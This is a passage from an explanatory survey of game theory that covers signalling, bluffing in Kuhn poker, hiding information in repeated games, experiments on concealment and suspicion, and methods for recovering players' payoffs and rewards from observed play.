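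A costly signal can also be informative when everyone pays the same cost, provided some people gain more than others from being believed. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that Crawford and Sobel's model can have new equilibria if the sender can also destroy money in front of the receiver.

Kuhn's game shows that a potential loss can make an action informative even when the players' goals are completely opposed. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes and found that bluffing stops once the bet is at least twice the ante. The first player then always opens with a pass, and the second player bets only with the king, so a bet reveals the king for certain. Suppose the ante is 1, the bet is 3 and the second player has the jack. Half the time the first player has the king, calls the bluff and wins 4. Otherwise the first player has the queen, and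 the bluff wins at most 1. Bluffing therefore loses at least 1.5 on average, while passing loses only 1.

When receivers can check evidence, senders can withhold information but not lie, so silence is informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models that make this assumption, an older approach, from models of costless talk. Suppose sellers have goods of quality 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and buyers pay the average quality of whatever remains unproved. If everyone stays silent, the price is 2, so sellers of quality 3 prove theirs. The price for silent sellers then falls to 1.5, so sellers of quality 2 prove theirs too, and only sellers of quality 1 stay silent. But Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that many experiments have found incomplete disclosure, and that one suggested reason is that senders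 think only a few steps ahead.

### When using information gives it away

An agent that acts repeatedly has another problem, because the observer can use what one action reveals to counter the next. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this in the 1960s for zero-sum games in which one player knows which game they are playing and the other, the observer, doesn't. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains their theory with an example like the one below. The game is A or B with equal probability and stays the same throughout. In each round, the informed player chooses a row and the observer chooses a column, and then both see the choices. The table shows the informed player's payoffs, and the observer's are the negatives of these.

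| | Game A, Left | Game A, Right | Game B, Left | Game B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, the informed player should choose Top in game A and Bottom in game B. This wins an average of 1/2, whatever the observer does. If play continues, an observer who has seen Top will choose Right from then on, and one who has seen Bottom will choose Left, so the informed player gets 0 in every later round.

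The informed player can instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin each round, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/4 per round. Over ten rounds, a player that uses the information immediately earns an average of 0.05 per round, while one that tosses a coin for nine rounds and uses the information only in the last earns 0.275.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the best the informed player can do in the long run. Let p be the observer's probability for game A, and let u(p) be the average payoff the informed player can guarantee per round if it acts as though it didn't know the game. The long-run value is

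cav u(p),

the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A concave function is one whose graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the informed player gains nothing in the long run by revealing anything.

The function cav u appears because the informed player can control how far the observer's beliefs move, though not their average. If the observer's belief starts at p = 1/2, the informed player can act so that the belief ends up at 3/4 half the time and at 1/4 the other half. The informed player's expected payoff is then the average of u(3/4) and u(1/4), which may be more than u(1/2).

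Renault gives an example in which this is the best approach. The informed player picks a row at the start and sticks to it, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B. The observer becomes better informed but never certain. In a third example, the informed player should reveal everything, because the observer can do nothing useful with the knowledge. The table shows the informed player's long-run average payoff in each case.

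| Example | Reveal everything | Reveal nothing | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and Bottom, as above | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4, by revealing nothing |
| Partial revelation | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing some |
| Harmless revelation | 0 | −1/4 | 0, by revealing everything |

All three games are zero-sum, so an observer who knows only that the other agent's goals are opposed to its own can't tell whether that agent's actions will reveal complete information, some or none. The observer also needs to know the payoffs.

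The theorem's proof relies on a limit to how long beliefs can keep changing. If two games are equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for game A can change by an average of at most 1/(2√T) per round over T rounds, which is 0.05 per round when T is 100. After enough rounds, the informed player must be acting almost as if it didn't know which game was being played, so it can earn only what such play allows.

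But the observer can calculate these probabilities only if it knows the informed player's strategy. The theorem also assumes that players care about their average payoff over a long time. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) proved that the informed player can still guarantee cav u(p) under a wider class of long-run payoffs, but in some of these games the observer can't prevent it from getting more.

### How well people hide and detect information

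*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which 33 pairs of people played the Top and Bottom game in versions lasting one to five rounds. In each round, either the informed player or the observer won 10 points. In the first round of any version with more than one round, the informed player should choose the revealing row about half the time. Informed players chose it in 89% of first rounds when the game lasted two rounds, and 58% when it lasted five. They knew to be more careful in longer games, but still revealed too much.

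Their information still helped them. In five-round games they averaged 2.65 points per round, somewhat less than the theoretical 3.07 but more than the 2.10 earned by people in the same role when neither player knew the game. In the published version of the study, Jacquemet and Koessler (2013) say that the value of information did not always match the theory's predictions but had the general properties it should.

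Observers used honest actions well but were bad at detecting misleading ones. In rounds after the first, they averaged 7.8 points when the informed player's earlier choices were mostly revealing, and 4.0 when those choices mostly pointed to the wrong game. The misled observers would have done better by tossing a coin, which would have earned them an average of at least 5 points whatever the informed player did.

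Observers still benefited overall from taking the actions seriously, because most informed players hid their information poorly. Histories were mostly misleading in only 208 of the 1,320 cases. Across all cases, observers averaged about 7.2 points, while guessing by coin toss against the same informed players would have averaged about 5.7.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* experimentally tested Crawford and Sobel's model, in which messages are free to send. As expected, senders revealed less when their preferences differed more from the receiver's, but they consistently revealed more than the model predicts. An observer who discounted people's actions and messages as heavily as equilibrium theory recommends would therefore lose some useful information. This may not apply to experienced opponents, who have had more practice at hiding what they know.

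Clear feedback helped people deal with misleading sources in the news-station experiment, but those stations misled at a fixed rate. An opponent can change its behaviour if it notices that the observer has started doing the opposite of what the opponent's actions suggest.

### Hidden preferences and sceptical observers

The same contest can arise when the hidden fact is what the agent wants. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and how far away each fruit was, then sets prices for a second apple and orange, and the buyer must buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

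A naive buyer considers only the current choice. If the apple is 8 steps away and the orange 2, it walks to the apple only if the apple is worth more than about 8, since the two options are then equally good:

8 − 8 = 2 − 2 = 0.

A seller who expects a naive buyer can infer this and charge just under 8 for the next apple. The inference is ordinary inverse planning, and it works as long as the buyer isn't reasoning about the seller.

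A strategic buyer considers what the seller will infer from its choices. Alon and colleagues measured the effect using mutual information, the average amount by which seeing an action reduces uncertainty about something hidden. In Kuhn poker, a player with the queen has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the opponent has the jack or the king, the same as for a coin toss. The opponent's first action removes 0.46 bits of this if the opponent always bets the king, and none if the opponent always passes. If the two players were partners, the first action could remove the whole bit. In the simulation, the strategic buyer's choices had less mutual information with its preferences than the naive buyer's did, especially when one of the fruits was close.

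A sceptical seller, who expects a strategic buyer, discounts some choices more than others. When the apple is only a step away, a strategic buyer takes it whatever its preferences, so the seller learns nothing and prices the two fruits equally. But if the buyer walks a long way for an apple when an orange is close, the seller treats this as stronger evidence that it likes apples than it would from a naive buyer, because a strategic buyer makes that trip only if it likes apples very much. With the apple 7 steps away, a strategic buyer becomes more likely than not to choose it only when it is worth about 7.5, compared with 7 for a naive buyer.

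Alon and colleagues also simulated a buyer who expects a sceptical seller. This buyer could hide only slightly more than the first strategic buyer could, because the sceptical seller's prices left it few opportunities. Hiding and scepticism therefore did not escalate endlessly in this simulation, though the buyer had only one choice to make before the seller set prices.

These agents tried only to maximise their own payoffs while taking account of what the other would infer, and received no reward for deception or scepticism itself. Alon and colleagues point out that modelling another agent's thoughts leads to deception only when the agents' interests differ. A partner demonstrating a task reasons about the observer in much the same way, but uses that reasoning to make the demonstration clearer.

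### The cost of too much suspicion

Suspicion protects an observer only if the other agent is strategic. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when the other agent isn't. In each of 12 rounds, a proposer offered a responder a share of 1 unit of money. If the responder rejected the offer, neither got anything.

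The simplest proposers either made random offers or raised their offers after a rejection and lowered them after an acceptance. A strategic proposer could gain by appearing random, because a responder who thinks offers are random has no reason to reject a low offer in the hope of a better one. A suspicious responder, which was prepared for this trick, did better against a strategic proposer than a less suspicious responder did. However, it needed an average of five rounds to recognise a proposer that really was random, while the less suspicious one needed two.

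The suspicious responder lost more when it met a simple proposer that adjusted its offers. This proposer's low opening offers didn't look like those of a strategic proposer, so the responder concluded that they were random and accepted most of them. The proposer raised its offers only after a rejection, so they stayed low, and the responder never saw evidence of its mistake. A less suspicious responder rejected the early offers and got better ones.

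Caution only partly explains this loss. The suspicious responder could consider only strategic and random proposers, but the actual proposer was simple. An observer that also considered simple proposers might have recognised this one, and could still have protected itself against a strategic one.

In Kuhn poker, a player holding the queen can go wrong by either trusting or distrusting the opponent's bets. A player who thinks every bet means the king will always fold, so the opponent can profit by bluffing with every jack. If the player instead treats bets as uninformative, they will think the jack and the king equally likely and always call, and the opponent can profit by betting only the king. Neither mistake loses money unless the opponent notices it and departs from the equilibrium, because calling and folding with the queen are equally good against equilibrium play. The player who always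 folds may never discover the mistake, because folding ends the hand before the opponent has to show the card.

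## Recovering payoffs from play in one-shot games

A poker player can work out what a bet means because the rules state what each outcome is worth, but someone observing a market or a road often sees the actions without knowing the payoffs. Inverse game theory studies how to recover those payoffs. The observer assumes a solution concept, which specifies how payoffs lead to joint behaviour, and looks for payoff functions that could have produced the observed actions. The set of all such functions is called the feasible payoff set.

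The set of payoffs that make the observed play an equilibrium is never empty, because it always includes payoffs of zero for every outcome. With those payoffs, no player can gain by acting differently, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. It is more useful to ask how much else the set contains.

### What one equilibrium reveals

Let A(i, j) be the row player's payoff when it chooses row i and the other player chooses column j, and let y(j) be the probability of column j. If the row player always chooses row r in a Nash equilibrium, then for every other row i,

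Σ y(j) × A(r, j) ≥ Σ y(j) × A(i, j),

where the sums run over the columns. If the row player mixes several rows, those rows must all have the same expected payoff, and no other row can have a higher one. Similar conditions apply to the column player.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a stag hunt to show how little these conditions rule out. Each player chooses Stag or Hare. Each player gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and 0 otherwise. An observer who sees both choose Stag can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to Hare alone. This gives two inequalities involving four of the game's eight payoffs, and the other four can take any value. The table shows the original game and two others that fit the same play.

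| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Original game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A player who expects the other to choose Hare should choose Hare in the original game but Stag in both alternatives. The players still have common goals in the first alternative. In the second, if both are choosing Stag, a player who switches to Hare lowers the other's payoff by 3 without lowering its own.

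### What imperfect choices add

A player who always chooses Stag doesn't reveal how strongly it prefers Stag. A player who sometimes chooses the worse action reveals more, if the observer knows how mistakes depend on payoffs. The most common form of quantal response equilibrium uses the softmax rule, with each player responding to the other's actual policy. For any two actions a and a′, it implies

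log[P(a) / P(a′)] = λ × [U(a) − U(a′)],

where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and λ is the precision, which sets how consistently the player chooses better actions. At a precision of 2, an action that is better by 1 is about 7.4 times as likely. An observer who knows the precision can divide the log-odds by λ to get the difference in expected payoff.

Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to the stag hunt, with a precision of 0.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 then chooses Stag 78% of the time and player 2 chooses it 89% of the time. Let s be the advantage of Stag when the other player chooses Stag, and h the advantage of Hare when the other chooses Hare. If the observer knows the precisions and knows that s and h are the same for both players, it has two equations:

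0.89s − 0.11h = log(0.78 / 0.22) / 0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78s − 0.22h = log(0.89 / 0.11) / 1 ≈ 2.09.

The solution is s ≈ 3 and h ≈ 1, as in the original game, which rules out both alternatives.

This answer depends on the players having the same payoffs and different precisions, and on the observer knowing those precisions. If the players had the same precision, they would choose Stag equally often, and the two equations would be identical. If their payoffs could differ, each player's choices would give one equation with two unknowns. If the observer didn't know the precisions, it couldn't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

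Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, the observer can recover only how good each action is on average against the other player's policy. Suppose two players both choose each of two actions half the time. They might be playing matching pennies or a coordination game, or they might not care about the outcome. Watching one of them play with a partner who favours one action would help, because a player who wants to match would choose that action more often and one who wants to differ would choose it less often.

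Freihaut and Ramponi also prefer quantal response on the grounds that it leaves each game with only one equilibrium. That is true only if choices are noisy enough. When both players have a precision of 5, the stag hunt has one equilibrium in which they almost always choose Stag and another in which each chooses Hare more than 99% of the time. The log-odds formula holds in both equilibria, so the observer can still use it.

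### The same play from different goals

Some differences in goals leave no trace in play, even if the observer knows the precision. Suppose two players each choose x = 0 or x = 1, and each receives minus its own x plus b times the other's:

u₁ = −x₁ + b × x₂

u₂ = −x₂ + b × x₁.

Choosing 1 costs a player 1 and changes the other player's payoff by b. The relation between their goals depends entirely on b.

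| Choices of players 1 and 2 | b = −1 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3, −1 |
| 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

With b = −1, the players have identical payoffs. With b = 1, the game is zero-sum. With b = 3, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 1 means cooperating.

Player 1 gets b × x₂ from choosing 0 and b × x₂ − 1 from choosing 1. Choosing 0 is therefore better by 1, whatever b is and whatever player 2 does. At a precision of 2, each player chooses 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. In 1,000 rounds, both players will choose 0 about 776 times, exactly one will choose 1 about 210 times, and both will choose 1 about 14 times.

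These figures are the same for every b, so an observer who counts actions will predict equally well in all three games. But any record of play is also equally likely under every b, so Bayes' rule leaves the observer's beliefs about b unchanged, however long the record.

An assumption about goals can supply the missing value. Suppose the observer doesn't know that choosing 1 costs 1, and writes player 1's payoff as −c × x₁ + b × x₂, with the same c and b for player 2. The log-odds show that c = log(0.88 / 0.12) / 2, or about 1. What the observer concludes about b then depends on its assumption:

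- If it assumes a zero-sum game, whatever player 2 loses by choosing 1 must be player 1's gain, so b = c = 1.
- If it assumes common payoffs, whatever player 2 loses by choosing 1 must be player 1's loss too, so b = −c = −1.

Both answers fit the play perfectly. If b is really 3, both are wrong, which matters to anyone deciding whether to offer the players a binding agreement to choose 1. Under the agreement, each player would gain 2 compared with both choosing 0, but the first observer would expect no change and the second would expect each player to lose 2.

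The inferred payoffs also depend on the solution concept the observer assumes. Each choice of 1 changes the players' total payoff by b − c. An observer that assumed the players were cooperating to maximise this total would infer from the same play that b − c = −1, so b = 0 if c = 1. Players who were actually cooperating with b = 3 would choose 1 about 98% of the time. So b affects how cooperating players behave, but the observer can use this to infer b only if it knows that they are cooperating.

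The zero-sum calculation is a small case of the method in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In a zero-sum game where the players have m and n actions, the log-odds give m + n − 2 linear equations. If the payoffs depend on d unknown parameters, there is a unique answer exactly when d of these equations are independent. With N observations, the squared error in the payoffs then shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If fewer than d equations are independent, the method returns a set of parameters that fit.

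The game with c and b has two unknowns and two independent equations, so it meets the condition for a unique answer. Given play from the b = 3 game, the method would therefore give b = 1, and more data would only make that estimate more precise. The mathematics is sound, since Liao and colleagues take it as given that the game is zero-sum. But an observer who isn't sure of that can't treat a precise estimate as evidence that the assumption is right.

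### Payoffs that never affect play

The term b × x₂ has no effect on player 1's choice because player 1 can't change x₂. More generally, adding any function of the other players' actions to a player's payoff changes the expected payoff of each of the player's own actions by the same amount. The log-odds and the Nash conditions depend only on differences between those expected payoffs, so self-interested behaviour stays the same.

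In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) use this fact to split any game into three parts. The first, the nonstrategic part, is each player's average payoff over its own actions, calculated separately for each combination of the other players' actions. Subtracting these averages leaves a game with the same incentives, which splits in exactly one way into a potential part and a harmonic part.

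In the potential part, the players' incentives are the same as if they all shared a single payoff function, called the potential. In the harmonic part, incentives form cycles, as in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where at least one player usually wants to switch actions. The table shows how many independent numbers describe each part of a two-player game.

| Actions per player | All payoffs | Potential part | Harmonic part | Nonstrategic part |
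|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 200 | 99 | 81 | 20 |

Half of the information in the payoffs of a two-by-two game therefore never affects self-interested play. That share falls as the number of actions grows, but the observer's task doesn't get easier. When each player has ten actions, the log-odds supply only 18 equations for the 180 numbers that affect incentives.

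In the game with b, player 1's average payoff over its two actions is b × x₂ − ½. Subtracting this average leaves ½ for choosing 0 and −½ for choosing 1, neither of which depends on b. The remaining game is purely potential, with potential −x₁ − x₂, which is also the payoff both players receive when b = −1. So in all three versions the players act as if they had common goals, even when the game is zero-sum.

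The harmonic part reflects conflict that gives players a reason to keep changing their actions. Candogan and colleagues describe it more broadly, as representing conflicts between the players' interests, but the zero-sum version of this game has no harmonic part even though the players' interests conflict. Players can also harm each other without giving either a reason to act differently, and this conflict belongs to the nonstrategic part. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the decomposition to score how close a game is to a potential game. Since the score depends only on incentives, it is the same for every b.

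The simpler split that helped explain Shapley's cycle does depend on b. The average of the two players' payoffs is (b − 1)(x₁ + x₂) / 2, which is zero in the zero-sum version, and half the difference between them is (b + 1)(x₂ − x₁) / 2, which is zero when payoffs are identical. These two quantities describe how the players' goals relate, so nobody can calculate them from play alone.

The nonstrategic part also affects how good an equilibrium is for the players. With b = −1, they can do no better than both choosing 0, but with b = 3, they would both prefer that both choose 1. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only this part of a game can make its equilibria coincide with the outcomes where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

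### Finding payoffs in large games

In games with many players, even writing down the payoffs is difficult. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 possible combinations of actions, and each player needs a payoff for every one. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies games whose payoffs can be described more briefly. For example, if each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours, 16 numbers per player are enough.

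Kuleshov and Schrijvers's method works for correlated equilibria, a broader class than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if a mediator had privately recommended an action to each of them and nobody could gain by disobeying. Once the observer knows how often each combination of actions occurs, the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in the payoffs. They show that, for most standard types of game with short descriptions, a computer can solve these inequalities in time that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the description.

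Finding payoffs that explain an observed Nash equilibrium is easier than finding an equilibrium, which is intractable in general even for two players. But this is only true if the observer knows the structure of the game, such as which players affect which. If the observer also has to infer the structure, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

Knowing the game's structure can also help the observer recover payoff terms that ordinary play doesn't reveal. In a congestion game, drivers choose roads, and the delay on each road depends on how many drivers use it. A driver's choices in light and heavy traffic show how much extra cars bother that driver, and therefore how much other drivers' choices affect that driver's payoff. The game with b has no such link, because a player's own choices never depend on b. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also let the observer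 combine several games, such as the same drivers' routes on days when different roads are closed, and each game can further narrow the set of possible payoffs.

When many payoff functions fit the observed behaviour, the observer needs a way to choose among them. Kuleshov and Schrijvers rule out the all-zero answer by making each player's payoff parameters add up to 1, and suggest favouring simple payoff functions. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) picks the incenter, a central point of the set of payoff functions that fit, as the choice most robust to the observed behaviour.

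In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) put more weight on predicting behaviour, in both competitive and cooperative games. They use regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently, to decide which behaviour is consistent with what the observer has seen. They then choose the consistent prediction with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because it adds the fewest further assumptions.

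An observer that only wants to predict play in the same game doesn't need to choose the right payoffs, because every value of b predicts that each player will choose 1 about 12% of the time. The choice matters when the observer asks about something new, such as the binding agreement.

### What quantal response rules out

The log-odds formula assumes a particular pattern of mistakes. In the general theory of quantal response, a random error changes how good each action seems to the player, and the player picks the action that seems best. The softmax rule follows if the errors have one specific distribution. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) proved that without such a restriction, quantal response can explain any behaviour in any normal-form game, even under some strong assumptions about the errors.

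An observer who allows for any pattern of errors can't even tell which action a player prefers. Suppose a player chooses action 1 only 12% of the time. The softmax rule implies that it prefers action 0. But the player would behave in exactly the same way if action 1's payoff were higher by 1 and errors averaging zero changed its apparent advantage by −2 in 88% of rounds and by +14.67 in the other 12%.

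Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded to an earlier version of this result by restricting how choices can depend on payoffs. One of their conditions, that players choose better actions more often, rules out the example above. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that doesn't require a specific error distribution. It compares players' choices across games. If the payoffs change but the pattern of errors stays the same, choices should shift, on balance, towards the actions that have improved.

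These restrictions make quantal response testable when the experimenter knows the payoffs. They don't help recover b, because b doesn't affect which action is better or by how much.

### How much data an observer needs

So far the observer has known the players' exact policies. In practice it sees a limited number of actions and has to estimate the policies from them. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, worked out how many observations it takes to estimate the whole feasible payoff set of a two-player game. They measure error as the largest distance from any payoff table in one set, true or estimated, to the nearest table in the other set.

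If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no number of observations is always enough to recover the set of feasible payoffs. Suppose player 2 always chooses the first column. If player 1 always chooses the second row, that row's payoff in the first column must be at least as high as the first row's. If player 1 instead chooses the first row once in a million rounds, the two payoffs must be exactly equal. These two policies look the same in any ordinary sample, but they have very different sets of feasible payoffs.

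Barbara and colleagues offer two ways round this. One is to assume that players choose every action they use at all with at least some minimum probability. The observer then needs enough data to see all of those actions. If a player uses an action 1% of the time, it takes about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Beyond that, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to

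[n + log(1/δ)] / ε²,

where n is the number of actions per player, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data.

The other way is to assume only that no player could gain more than a small amount α by changing its policy. The number of observations then grows in proportion to

[n + log(1/δ)] / (ε² × α),

at least when ε is small. A stricter assumption about the players' rationality, meaning a smaller α, therefore requires more data.

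In both cases, a simple method achieves the best possible rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each player chooses each action, treats these frequencies as the players' policies, and returns all the payoffs that would make them an equilibrium. The rates are the same whether or not the observer assumes a zero-sum game, although that assumption gives a much smaller set. More data makes the estimate of the set more accurate but doesn't reduce the set to a single answer.

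### Tests with simulated drivers and firms

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares three ways of estimating the payoffs of two players who each choose to go or wait. The first, an older method, looks for payoffs under which the observed frequencies are a correlated equilibrium. The second also assumes a correlated equilibrium, but finds the payoffs and equilibrium that together make the observed actions most likely. The third assumes each player uses the softmax rule to respond to the other's last action.

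Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested the methods on an abstract game of chicken and on a game based on two cars approaching a junction in a traffic simulator. In both, they drew the actions from a correlated equilibrium of a game with known payoffs. The table shows the average error in the estimated payoff weights after 2,000 observations.

| Method | Chicken | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older correlated equilibrium method | 0.126 | 0.111 |
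| Maximum-likelihood correlated equilibrium | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Softmax response to the last action | 0.131 | 0.043 |

The second method did best, but the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes. The errors for chicken are also large. The true weights were 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, so guessing 0.5 for each would give an average error of 0.15, only slightly higher than that of two of the methods.

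In another test, each simulated driver received instructions from a signalling device. The maximum-likelihood method predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for the older method. When the drivers acted without coordination, the softmax method was 72.6% accurate. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues say the other two methods no longer matched the drivers' behaviour well, but give no accuracy figures for them, so it isn't clear how much the wrong solution concept reduced accuracy.

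Real players may also be only near an equilibrium, or the observer may measure their actions inaccurately. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, deal with this by choosing the payoffs under which players had the least to gain by acting differently. For each observation, the method adds up

max over aᵢ′ of [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)]

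for all the players, where a is the observed combination of actions and aᵢ′ is an alternative action for player i. It then averages the totals. The computer only has to find each player's best reply to what the others did, which is usually much easier than finding an equilibrium.

Feik and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated markets in which 20 firms decided how much to sell in up to seven places. They compared it with an older method based on the slope of each firm's payoff at the observed quantities. With almost no noise, both methods predicted new equilibria nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the observed quantities, the older method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's rose slowly. Extra observations improved the new method's predictions when the data were noisy, but made the older method's worse.

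The older method failed because it could fit inconsistent observations by making the firms' payoffs nearly flat, so that no choice seemed to matter much. This is close to the all-zero answer, which fits any behaviour. The two methods are identical when a player's payoff is linear in its own action, so the new method has no advantage in that case.

The new method could also fail in the game with b. A player who chooses 1 could have gained c by choosing 0, whatever b is. The two players together choose 1 an average of 0.24 times per round, so the method minimises 0.24c. Feik and colleagues suggest preventing an all-zero answer by, for example, requiring the parameters to be non-negative and add up to 1. With that rule, the best-scoring answer is c = 0 and b = 1, which wrongly implies that players don't care what they themselves choose.

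Their simulated markets avoid this problem because every term in a firm's payoff involves the firm's own quantity. But they point out that even in these markets, a method can predict equilibria perfectly and still get the payoffs wrong.

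## Recovering rewards from behaviour over time

A shop may sell at a loss this year to drive out a rival, and a driver may take a slow road now to reach a fast one later. Payoffs from a single round would not explain either choice. Inverse reinforcement learning handles such cases by searching for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense over many rounds.

For one agent, the observer looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour earns the highest total over time. A reward that is t rounds away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Many reward functions usually fit. Suppose a woman two steps from a café can step towards it or stand still, and she walks straight there. She may get a reward of 1 for arriving, or she may get nothing for arriving but dislike standing still. Even her mistakes may not show which is true. If γ is 0.9, a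 person who loses 0.09 by standing still two steps away and 0.1 by standing still one step away follows the same softmax policy as a person who gets 1 for arriving. Their behaviour differs only if something changes, such as the café closing. Watching several people can therefore help. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for recovering rewards, up to a constant, from people who share the same rewards but have different discount factors or surroundings.

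### When other agents also choose

With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which each player's reward and the next state can depend on everyone's actions. The simplest approach is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use financial trading to explain when this is reasonable. In a market with many traders, their activities largely cancel out, so each trader can treat the rest as random. But if a few traders dominate, each of them has to consider what the others might do.

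An observer who treats player 2 as scenery can recover, at best, player 1's average reward for each action a in each state s:

R̄₁(s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) × R₁(s, a, b),

where the sum runs over player 2's actions b, and ν is player 2's policy. This average is correct only while player 2 keeps behaving in the same way.

Recovering the full reward function is much harder. One of Lin and colleagues' test games has 72 states and gives each player four moves, so there are 16 joint actions in each state and 1,152 reward values to recover for each player. A player's policy supplies only three independent probabilities per state, 216 in all, so the observer also has to rely on assumptions, including one about how the players relate to each other.

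### Five assumptions about how players relate

Lin and colleagues solve the problem for two players under five solution concepts. The last column of the table applies each concept to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Solution concept | What the players are assumed to do | Play in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | Maximise their total reward, even at one player's expense | Both cooperate |
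| Adversarial equilibrium | Play a Nash equilibrium in which neither is hurt if the other deviates | Both defect |
| Coordination equilibrium | Play a Nash equilibrium that gives each player its highest possible reward | None exists |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward | Both defect |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward | Both defect |

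The cooperative strategy and the coordination equilibrium both describe players who work together, but for different reasons. In a coordination equilibrium, selfish players cooperate because doing so gives each of them the most reward. Under the cooperative strategy, a player may give something up for the team, like a basketball player who passes to a teammate with a better shot.

Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is adversarial, but games that are not zero-sum can have adversarial equilibria too. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Lin and colleagues give the non-zero-sum example of two power suppliers competing for customers in a local market.

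### Opposite conclusions from the same play

The adversarial and coordination equilibria show most clearly how the assumed relationship affects what an observer concludes. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be player i's long-term value from joint action a in state s: the reward now, plus the discounted rewards that follow if both players then return to their observed policies, π. Both concepts start from the Nash condition that no player gains by deviating alone. For every state, every player i and every action aᵢ,

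Qᵢ(s, π) ≥ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

An adversarial equilibrium adds that a player is never hurt when the other one deviates:

Qᵢ(s, π) ≤ Qᵢ(s, πᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every action a₋ᵢ of the other player.

A coordination equilibrium instead adds that no joint action would give either player more:

Qᵢ(s, π) ≥ Qᵢ(s, a) for every joint action a.

Suppose both players always choose their first action in some state. The table shows what an observer can conclude about the long-term value player 1 would get if the players did something else.

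| Assumption | If only player 1 switched | If only player 2 switched | If both switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No higher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adversarial equilibrium | No higher | No lower | Unknown |
| Coordination equilibrium | No higher | No higher | No higher |

From the same actions, an observer who assumes an adversarial equilibrium concludes that player 2 is doing the worst thing it could do to player 1, while one who assumes a coordination equilibrium concludes that player 2 is doing the best thing it could do for player 1. Both observers agree about player 1's own options. In the game where b was the effect of one player's choice on the other, if both players always chose 0, the first observer would conclude that b ≥ 0 and the second that b ≤ 0.

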